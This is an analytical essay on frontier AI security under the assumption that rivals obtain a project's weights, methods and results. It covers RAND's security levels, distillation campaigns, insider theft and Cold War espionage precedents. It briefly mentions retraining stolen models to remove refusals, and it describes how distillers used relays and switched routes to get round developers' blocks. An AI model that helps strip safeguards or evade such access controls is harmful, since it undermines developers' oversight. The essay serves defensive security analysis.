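# Running a frontier AI project on the assumption that rivals already see everything

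## What does it mean to assume that rivals see everything?

A frontier AI project is a company or public program that builds AI models at least as capable as the best of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run such projects, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are close behind. Most of what these projects produce is information, which is easy to copy. A rival state that gets it may catch up at a small fraction of the original cost.

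The full-visibility assumption is a rule for planning a frontier AI project. The project's leaders suppose that rival states will obtain its trained models, code and research results soon after it produces them, and then ask which of their plans would still work. They stand to lose the project's lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the project's current capability. If everything leaks, the lead shrinks to the time the rival takes to copy the material and put it to use.

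### What leaks, and what a thief can do with it

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training. For a frontier model, they fill a file that can run to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND, focuses on this file because it is so expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the file avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. In 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The file itself may reveal the architecture, which is the structure that the numbers fit into.

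The thief can also retrain the model to answer dangerous requests that the developer trained it to refuse. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, finds several other motives for theft weak. Selling public access to a stolen model is poor business, because the developer has more chips and can undercut the thief. Selling the file to other governments brings in little money if freely available models lag the frontier by only a couple of months. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that the developer uses for its own research. If that model makes AI research five times faster inside the company, a state that copies it can hope for the same speed-up, provided it has the chips to run enough copies. Even then, the file reveals little about how the model was made beyond its architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, in which case the thief can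 try asking the model about them.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models more efficiently, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean training data. This know-how sits in code and in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to such methods. According to the paper, stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen method gives a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it in every later model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A rival who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but every language model it went on to train would have been better.

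Compute is the computing power available to train and run models, and effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. They also report that developers have meanwhile increased the compute used to train frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, these trends make effective compute grow roughly fifteenfold a year. A rival who sees all the methods gets the efficiency gains for free but still has to buy the additional compute.

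In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a much higher estimate of what the secrets are worth. He assumes that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, so a three-year lead in methods would give a factor of about 30. He expects American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and concludes that their secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. That figure holds only until a rival finds the same methods independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time this takes an insight's shelf life, and think it can range from weeks to years.

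Some secrets also leak more easily than others. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A full training pipeline, however, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and stealing the code saves a thief from having to rebuild the pipeline from a description. In either case, the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use the secret, but one without them can still sell it to someone better equipped.

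Results are what a project has learned from its experiments, including what failed and what its models can do. Outside AI, lawyers and economists call knowledge of the failures "negative information". *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* (Giri, Pastor and Freed, 2023) explains that it is valuable because someone who already knows the dead ends does not spend time and money on them. Courts have sometimes recognized this value, though they rarely issue injunctions to protect it. *Severed Knowledge* (2025), an article from the law firm Jones Day, describes a 2002 Connecticut ruling that kept an employee from joining a competitor, partly because the employee knew the "dead ends" in an employer's tests of new writing implements.

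Failed experiments can account for a large share of an AI project's spending. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, and said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The gap suggests that the final run is a small part of the expense, though it doesn't measure what the experiments cost, because the same hardware is also used for other work. A rival with the full record of experiments could skip much of the spending that comes before the final run.

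Aschenbrenner gives an older example of secrecy about a single result. In the fall of 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi had new measurements suggesting that graphite could serve in a nuclear chain reaction, and a colleague, Leo Szilard, pressed him to keep them secret. A few months later Walther Bothe, working in Germany, mistakenly concluded from his own measurements that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no other figure to check Bothe's against, and their project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner holds that this error doomed the German bomb effort, which may give too much weight to one measurement. It is safer to conclude that one published number, even without a design, could have exposed the mistake.

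A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. A project that sells access to its model therefore exposes part of it to every customer.

### A rule for planning

People who say that rivals see everything may mean that spies are already inside. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, wrote, "My own assumption is that all such American AI labs are fully penetrated". His "assumption" is a guess about a fact, and evidence could show it to be wrong. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the weaker claim that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage, which could be true even if nobody has stolen anything yet.

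Other people take the assumption to mean that no project could keep out a determined state. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, some of whom thought that fairly ordinary corporate measures, if thorough, would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Despite the alarm in his essay, Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be defended.

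The full-visibility assumption does not require either claim to be true. It is a rule for planning when a project's leaders cannot tell, which is often the case. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears of the vast majority of operations by well-resourced states. Finding no spies is therefore only weak evidence that a project has none.

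Let *p* be the probability that rivals have access, *L* the loss from relying on secrecy that has failed, and *C* the advantage given up by doing without secrecy that has in fact held. Assuming that rivals see everything is the better plan when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *C*, any probability above 10 percent justifies the assumption. Nobody has measured *C* or *L* for an AI project, and both will differ from one decision to the next. For example, *C* is close to zero for a training method that rivals will soon discover anyway, but it could be large if the assumption leads to delaying a whole project.

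The rule does harm if leaders treat it as permission to stop protecting the project. Careless security makes the assumption true, and it lets in many more parties than the one or two states that would have got in anyway.

### How strong an attacker to assume

One way to specify those parties is with RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes a system by the strongest kind of operation it should stop, and RAND gives a rough estimate of the resources behind each kind.

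| Level | What the system should stop | Resources behind one such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money and far more access |
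| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. In mid-2024, RAND judged that no organization could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first version of a standard for it. The leading states can mount an SL4-type operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets, and a frontier AI project would have to expect to be one of them.

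A project can also have different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use one scale for weights and another for algorithmic insights, as does AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of rapid AI progress. A company might hold its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, because a large file on a few guarded servers is easier to protect than what its researchers know. Full visibility is therefore a matter of degree. If a project is at SL4 for every asset, one or two states may still be able to steal everything, while everyone else is kept out.

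### Two precedents and a missing key

Cryptographers have planned for well-informed enemies since the nineteenth century. A cipher consists of a method, which all its users share, and a key, a short secret that they can change. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The famous one, as Hirsch (2015) recounts in *Kerckhoffs' Forgotten Principles*, is that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. An army can hardly hide a method that thousands of its clerks use every day, but it can hide a key and replace it if it leaks. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a reference article on a Tel Aviv University site, adds a point that fits AI projects well. Some opponents may not know everything but the key, but anyone analyzing the cipher should assume they do, because the goal is a system that holds against any enemy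 who lacks the key.

Network security specialists adopted a related rule, "assume breach", much later. Companies used to defend the edge of their network and trust whatever was inside it. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) point out that an intruder who gets past that edge can move around freely, and they describe designs that assume the attacker is already inside. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, goes a little further in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) and has defenders assume that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". It keeps the principle in its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026). Whether or not anyone has found an intruder, a network built this way refuses every request by default and checks the device as well as the password, so a spy who has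 a researcher's password but the wrong laptop can't get in. Administrators also divide the network into segments, which limits what a spy with the right laptop can reach.

"Assume breach" means limiting what an intruder can take. Under the full-visibility assumption, those limits have already failed and the intruder has everything. Kerckhoffs's principle is a closer model. It holds that a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. But it works only because the key stays secret, and it is not obvious what would serve as the key in an AI project.

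The weights make a bad key, even though they are a long string of secret numbers. Changing a cipher's key takes moments and makes the enemy's copy useless for new messages. A project that loses its weights has to pay for another training run to replace them, and the thief's copy still works. Secret methods are no better, because nobody can make a rival forget one. Under the full-visibility assumption, the rival already has both. The key therefore has to be something a rival can examine in every detail without possessing it.

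### Three candidates and one test

Chips fit that description, and the first strategy uses them to outpace rivals on computing power. Rivals may have the same recipe, but with fewer chips they train smaller models later and run fewer copies of them. How much this advantage matters depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the research that improves AI. Aschenbrenner rejects the idea that a project could give up on protecting its secrets and stay ahead by being faster. He thinks China may well be able to build more computing capacity than the United States, and that even if the United States won by a month or two, it would have no time to make the technology safe.

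Another candidate is work that a rival cannot undo by reading it. A project could prioritize defensive security research, using its models to find and fix weaknesses in the software its own side depends on before rivals use equally good models to attack it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how far a technology favors attackers or defenders when both have it.

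The remaining strategy is to add protections late in development. A project could save its strictest measures for the decisive steps, accepting that earlier work has leaked, or it could build protections into models and chips to make stolen copies less useful.

Each of them can be tested the same way, by asking what advantage remains once rivals have the weights, the code and the results, how long it lasts, and over whom. The answers may differ between rivals. A large stock of chips may give a project only a short lead over China, if Aschenbrenner is right about how fast China can build, but a much longer one over Russia, which in Banerjee's estimate lacks the computing infrastructure even to sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price.

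## How much do frontier AI projects leak, and could the leaks be stopped?

Rivals get some things from an AI project faster than others. They copy the abilities of released models in bulk, and American agencies have described in detail how they do it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The evidence that secrets and results leak is thinner than confident claims suggest, and much of it comes from unnamed witnesses or guesses about how many employees are spies.

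### What is documented

The clearest evidence of leaks is of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. If those answers include the model's reasoning, the rival can also teach its model how to work through a problem. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

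American developers restrict access from China, so the companies went through intermediaries. Some requests passed through cloud providers, and others through resellers whose systems hide who the customer is. A gray market of relays, known as "transfer stations", also disguises where requests come from. The companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. When an American developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. These checks could undermine the agencies' recommendation that developers subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation.

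The copying can be quick. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, less than four months before an advisory described this use.

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, and the agencies argue that it also omits the cost of the data the company got through distillation.

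Parts of the advisory deserve some caution. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Nobody has shown how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Some of the dates are also wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September. They also think only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than directing them. The difference may not matter much to a project that assumes rivals see everything, since a government that knows what its companies have can ask for it.

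In the same month, Anthropic made similar accusations against seven China-based laboratories, which it said had used proxy networks, fake accounts and harvested user exchanges (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Developers also make mistakes that help the copiers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that Xint's researchers found in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which Townsend says could make distillation cheaper.

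Insiders also take documents. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The jury found him guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage for the benefit of the Chinese government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts and upheld the others. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that it didn't prove Ding had knowingly worked with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

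After the August ruling, the Ding case can't serve as proof that China has penetrated American AI companies, though people often cite it that way. It does show that an employee working clumsily could take hundreds of confidential documents from one of the largest technology companies, so a company like that has reason to worry about a more competent thief.

Code also leaks, sometimes without theft. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. The tool runs on the customer's computer and sends work to a model on Anthropic's servers. Competitors could therefore study how Anthropic gets useful work out of its model, but they did not get the model itself.

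Six months later, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They say they reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the vulnerabilities to the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Their team was much smaller than the ten experienced professionals RAND assumes for an attack at SL3, or the hundred it assumes at SL4.

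Unauthorized access to a model is also a kind of leak. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that a group of unauthorized users had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly found the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. The users never had the weights, but distillation requires only access, so withholding a model from sale does not fully prevent distillation if outside firms can still use the model.

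### What rests on unnamed testimony

The case that states already have the weights comes mostly from one source, a report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris that the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that all the American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. It also says that insiders at the laboratories told the Harrises, during an earlier investigation between 2022 and early 2024, that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke at work that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything they did.

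The Harrises interviewed more than a hundred specialists for the 2025 study, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former operators of state hacking campaigns. People with such jobs often can't speak under their own names, but the Harrises do not identify the stolen models or explain how the insiders knew of the thefts, and they black out part of the text. A researcher who sees poor security every day might reasonably conclude that a theft has occurred without having seen evidence of one.

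The public incidents that the Harrises cite in support are real but smaller. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and others, with state backing, obtained a key from Microsoft that opened encrypted customer data. The Harrises also link to a press report about a break-in that exposed internal secrets at OpenAI. The public learned of it only a year later. A company can know about a breach and keep quiet, so a lack of reported breaches doesn't prove that none happened.

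The Harrises think that most executives underestimate how good state espionage is. A former OpenAI researcher, in a comment included in the study, disagrees about OpenAI. The researcher's guess is that the company's leaders understand the danger well enough but "don't care", because they expect only mild punishment for bad security and would lose the race if they slowed down to fix it. Like the Harrises, the researcher thinks that China has probably penetrated the company.

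As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen frontier weights. In February 2026 Google said it had seen more attempts to copy its models through ordinary access, but had not observed advanced hacking groups attacking frontier models directly, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). The accusations in the September advisory also concern distillation.

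The distillation campaigns are a small piece of evidence against regular theft of model weights. A company that had Claude's weights could generate as much training data as it liked on its own chips, without fake accounts, and nobody could cut it off or feed it altered answers. The six Chinese companies put a lot of effort into distillation instead, so they may not have had the weights of the models they were distilling. But the Chinese state could hold stolen weights and keep them from commercial companies, to hide the theft or to use the models for its own hacking. The companies may also lack the chips to run a large stolen model at the necessary scale.

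On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 for their weights (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). So neither company can reliably stop a state from stealing its weights. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt how precise the ratings are.

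In an August risk report, though, Anthropic had described state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, along with sophisticated insiders, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It conceded that no frontier developer could stop them yet. If a leading state has made these companies a top priority, which is very plausible, their present defenses are at least two levels too low.

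### Why secrets are harder to keep than weights

Stealing a model's weights means taking far more data than stealing a project's secrets. In the *Security Forecast* for AI 2027, from April 2025, Romeo Dean assumes that a frontier model's weights take up about 2 terabytes. Dean counts a theft of secrets as successful if the thief gets a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information that a project produces in a month. That tenth is 1 kilobyte, or roughly 170 words of plain English. Dean estimates that the two thefts differ in size by a factor of around a million, but 2 terabytes is 2 billion times as large as 1 kilobyte.

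An ordinary home connection could send two terabytes in a month, at a steady rate of about 6 megabits a second. The file's size helps the defender when the company limits what can leave its data centers. If an intruder can send only a hundredth of that rate without setting off an alarm, the theft would take more than eight years, and by then the model would be obsolete. Compressing the file first would shorten the theft. A kilobyte of secrets, about 170 words, would pass through the same channel in about an eighth of a second, and a person could also memorize it and walk out.

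Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its algorithmic secrets in late 2024, and expected the number to reach about 2,000 in 2026. Dean assumes that 0.5 percent of them, or 5 people, were leaking to China at the start, as spies or under coercion, and that the share would peak at 1 percent, or perhaps 20 people, in 2026. The 0.5 percent figure is roughly the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. The estimate rests on that one historical case and on anonymous polls of security professionals, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

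Even with a much lower rate, a large project would probably have a leak. If *n* people have access and each is compromised with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that the project has no compromised employee is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 1,000 people and a rate of 0.5 percent, that chance is less than 1 percent. Cutting the rate to one person in 2,000 raises it only to about 61 percent. Also cutting the number of people to 100 raises it to about 95 percent.

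In the *AI 2027* scenario, the American company cuts the number of staff with access to about 200 and then to 100 as AI takes over more of the research in 2027, and the last spy loses access along the way. At Dean's peak rate of 1 percent, a group of 100 has only a 37 percent chance of containing no spy, so the company would also need better vetting. A project can lock out nine-tenths of its researchers without crippling itself only if its AI systems can already do most of the research.

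Dean forecast that the leading American companies would protect their weights at level 2 until 2026 and reach level 3 during that year. The reviews that the *Financial Times* described put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3, so this forecast was about right or a little optimistic. Dean expected no such improvement for secrets. The forecast was that through 2026, American companies would be unable to stop an attacker with a million dollars from stealing a kilobyte of secrets a month, and Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough.

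### What it would take to keep secrets

A year after that forecast, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were less pessimistic. They accept that methods are much harder to protect than weights, but consider the problem "not intractable". For their study, twenty experts in AI and security rated how feasible various attacks would be for attackers of different strengths. These ratings are informed opinion and have not been tested experimentally.

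The study lists 44 ways to steal a method. Most also apply to weights, but the researchers added six because a person can learn an idea, unlike a 2-terabyte file, by hearing or seeing it. A former employee can take an idea to a new job, or a stranger can read it off a laptop screen on a train. The experts worried most about people. They also thought even amateurs could carry out several kinds of attack, including using exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These attacks exploit carelessness, and a company can prevent many of them at little cost.

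Stopping a state requires far stricter security. At level 3, the company bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research and monitors staff for unusual behavior. At level 4, it restricts international travel, screens people as they leave secure workspaces and disconnects networks that handle sensitive methods from the outside world. It may also give each group of employees a different piece of false information so that it can trace a leak to its source. At level 5, it provides living quarters on site and bans remote work. Some of the facilities would take years to build, and companies may need government help to reach the top two levels.

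All these levels rely on dividing knowledge into compartments, so that no single spy can learn everything. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Such separation suits a factory better than AI research, where progress often comes from combining an idea about data with one about architecture. The researchers acknowledge this conflict and add that a company's own AI tools can undo the separation, because a coding assistant that has read the whole codebase may show employees material from compartments they cannot enter. Weights are simpler to isolate, since a company can keep them only on servers, never on laptops, which removes a whole class of attacks, but isolating methods completely may be impossible.

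The experts disagreed most about whether the strictest measures are worthwhile. Neither side denied the danger of leaks or the drawbacks of the measures. They disagreed about how valuable the secrets are, which depends partly on how soon rivals would have found them anyway. If the measures slowed research by a quarter, the project would lose three months of progress a year. That loss would be too great if a typical method stays exclusive for only six weeks, but it could be justified if, without leaks, the methods would stay exclusive for years and the rival has enough chips to exploit them.

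### Can a company keep its weights from a state?

Some people in the field think that protecting weights is hopeless too. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage half-jokingly calls them "security doomers". His essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written shortly after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, defines them as people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

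Brundage disagrees with the doomers but takes their arguments seriously. Attackers have many ways in and need only one to work. States will also spend heavily on an important target. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and it worked even though Iran guarded the plant closely. AI companies rely on chips and software from many suppliers, any of which could be the weak point. Their rivals are at most a few months behind, so a company that halved its speed to improve security would lose its lead. The usual government remedy, security clearances for everyone, would exclude the many foreign researchers the companies depend on.

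Brundage proposes reducing how much the company has to defend. Most uses of a model, even inside the company that made it, do not require direct access to the weights, because people only send the model a question and get text back. The company can therefore keep the weights in a heavily guarded data center and let only questions and answers pass. Equipment at both ends of every cable would allow certain kinds of data through, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a review. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights, and nobody would be allowed near the chips alone. Brundage says nobody has given a good reason why this is impossible, but does not claim that any of it is easy.

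Two precedents are supposed to show that such security can work. Countries have kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use without terrorists getting any of them. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites have generally protected the secret keys needed for secure communication over the internet.

Neither precedent is as close as Brundage needs. Guards can notice that a warhead is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The keys are a better comparison because they too are information, though they are also tiny, and their owners can keep them in specialized devices that use them without releasing them. But a company has to spread a model's weights over large numbers of chips that serve customers day and night.

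Chips with similar protections would narrow the difference. Confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted even while a machine is processing it, would let a company run a model without exposing its weights to whoever controls the machine. But when Brundage was writing, the available versions did not yet work for models as large as the ones companies were selling.

Brundage's argument survives in a limited form. It shows that a defender can exploit the size of the weights and the fact that few people need direct access to them, and that algorithmic secrets have neither feature. Brundage acknowledges this and expects that trying to protect most of these secrets would be too expensive. In Brundage's view, they matter less than they seem to because a rival can profit from them only by using chips to train or run a model, and governments can control the supply of chips. Some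 of the doomers could agree with all of that. The remaining dispute is over how long it would take to protect the weights and whether anyone will pay for it in time.

In *AI 2027*, going from level 3 to level 5 security for model weights takes about twelve months, even with the government treating the work as a top priority. The security professionals whom Dean polled mostly thought that companies would need government help and more than six months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has securely reached level 3, so a project that started now might be exposed to the strongest states until 2028. Even if a model's weights are fully protected, rivals can copy some of its abilities by training on the answers it gives customers. Brundage thinks people overrate this method, called distillation, and notes that DeepSeek's R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models. That was before the agencies described campaigns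 on the present scale, but their advisory contains no measurements that would settle how closely a copy can match the original.

### How well the assumption holds for each asset

The full-visibility assumption is nearly accurate for abilities that a rival can distill. A project that sells a model should expect foreign companies to begin copying it soon after release. Blocking accounts and altering answers will raise their costs, but the six Chinese companies have already adapted to both. The copies may be worse than the original, so a project can expect to keep some advantage, but it can't choose how much. The assumption is less accurate for a model that the project keeps in-house and doesn't let contractors use.

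There is little direct evidence that algorithmic secrets leak. Ding took documents about chips, and the Hacktron team reported what it found. No public case shows a state obtaining a frontier company's unpublished training methods. It is still reasonable to assume that this happens, because it would be so easy. A large project has thousands of people who know something useful. A few may be working for someone else, and others will take what they know to their next employer without thinking of it as theft. Until a project is willing to accept the restrictions of something like level 4, its leaders should assume that any short, powerful idea will stay exclusive for months at best. Long, intricate code may stay exclusive longer.

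Results probably leak in pieces. "We tried that and it didn't work" is shorter than almost any method, and researchers may feel freer to mention a failure than a trade secret. The full record of experiments is harder to leak because it is large and makes sense only to someone who knows the code that produced it. A rival is therefore likely to learn a project's main conclusions well before it gets the data behind them, and may not know how far to trust them. Neither the advisory nor the court case deals with results of this kind, so this is a judgment about what is easy to steal and is not based on any documented theft.

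The assumption is least certain for weights, but a project should still adopt it for now. In the earlier example, in which relying on failed secrecy does nine times as much harm as needlessly giving it up, a 10 percent chance of theft is enough to justify planning for it. A lower figure is hard to defend when the companies are at or below SL3 and the attacker may be a leading state with years to try. But weights are also the asset for which the answer could change. If a project builds the kind of data center that Brundage describes, its leaders could reasonably stop assuming that rivals have the weights of models trained there. They would still have to assume it for older models, because better security can't undo an earlier theft.

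## What happened to past programs that were thoroughly penetrated?

A program can lose its secrets to a rival and still keep its lead. During and after the Cold War, spies penetrated several of the world's most valuable technical programs, and historians now know roughly what the thieves gained. In most cases the thief still needed years to produce a working copy, because it also needed materials, machines and people who knew how to build from the design. But one theft, of the US Navy's cipher keys, was useful immediately, and stolen model weights are more like those keys than like a blueprint.

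### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, leaked badly. Known Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of its employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Most employees built or ran plants without knowing what the plants were for, so the share of spies among people who knew real secrets was higher. Two physicists, neither of whom started spying for money, did the most damage. Klaus Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany, and Ted Hall was 19 when he offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944.

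Both of them handed over the design of the plutonium implosion bomb. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that together they are large enough for a chain reaction. An implosion bomb squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives from all sides. Denser material needs less mass for a chain reaction, so the bomb gets more power from less fuel, but it is much harder to design. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed, and having the design from two sources reassured them that it wasn't American disinformation.

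Other spies supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data from a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government itself published the Smyth Report, an official history that showed which approaches were worth trying. The report left out crucial details, but the spies supplied some of them.

The Soviets also needed uranium, which spies could not send in useful quantities. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-grade ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed they had little ore. But in 1945, Soviet physicists searching occupied Germany found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. The historian David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head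 of the Soviet project, credited this find with saving about a year. Mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia later supplied more.

The Soviets' low-grade domestic ore made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium-235 for the simple kind of bomb, but they could use the ore to make plutonium in a reactor. The stolen implosion design saved them effort and also let them build a bomb from that plutonium, which undermined the Western attempt to control uranium ore.

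The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was a copy of the one the Americans tested in July 1945. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the spies saved it two or three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks they may have saved no time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked the stolen data before relying on it, though he accepts that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is a historian's judgment with no formal model behind it, but it seems more plausible, since checking a design usually takes less time than inventing one. Holloway also stresses that Soviet physicists could use the stolen material only because they were already so good. By 1949 they had designed a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951, but the leadership wanted the proven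 American design first.

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly after four years but kept an enormous lead in warheads. According to Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010*, it had about 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's roughly 5 in 1950, and about 2,400 to 200 in 1955. The Soviet stockpile didn't overtake the American one until the late 1970s. Both sides knew how to make the weapons, and the side with more reactors and enrichment plants made more.

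The larger stockpile did not preserve every advantage of the monopoly, because a rival with only a handful of bombs could already act more boldly. Stalin had refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. The communist victory in China also influenced him, so it is hard to say how much the spies contributed to his decision.

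### Copying IBM's computers

The Soviet Union took longer to copy an IBM computer than to copy the atomic bomb, even though much of the information it needed was public. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. In the late 1960s the Soviet government and its allies decided to base their own common line of computers on it, called the Unified System, or Ryad. Soviet factories had been producing many incompatible models with few programs for any of them, and a machine compatible with the System/360 could run the large stock of software that IBM and its customers had already written.

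IBM published manuals for the System/360 and supplied the operating system to its customers, so both were fairly easy to get. The Eastern bloc also obtained whole machines to take apart. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) reports that East German engineers had reverse engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970, including IBM's. By 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year.

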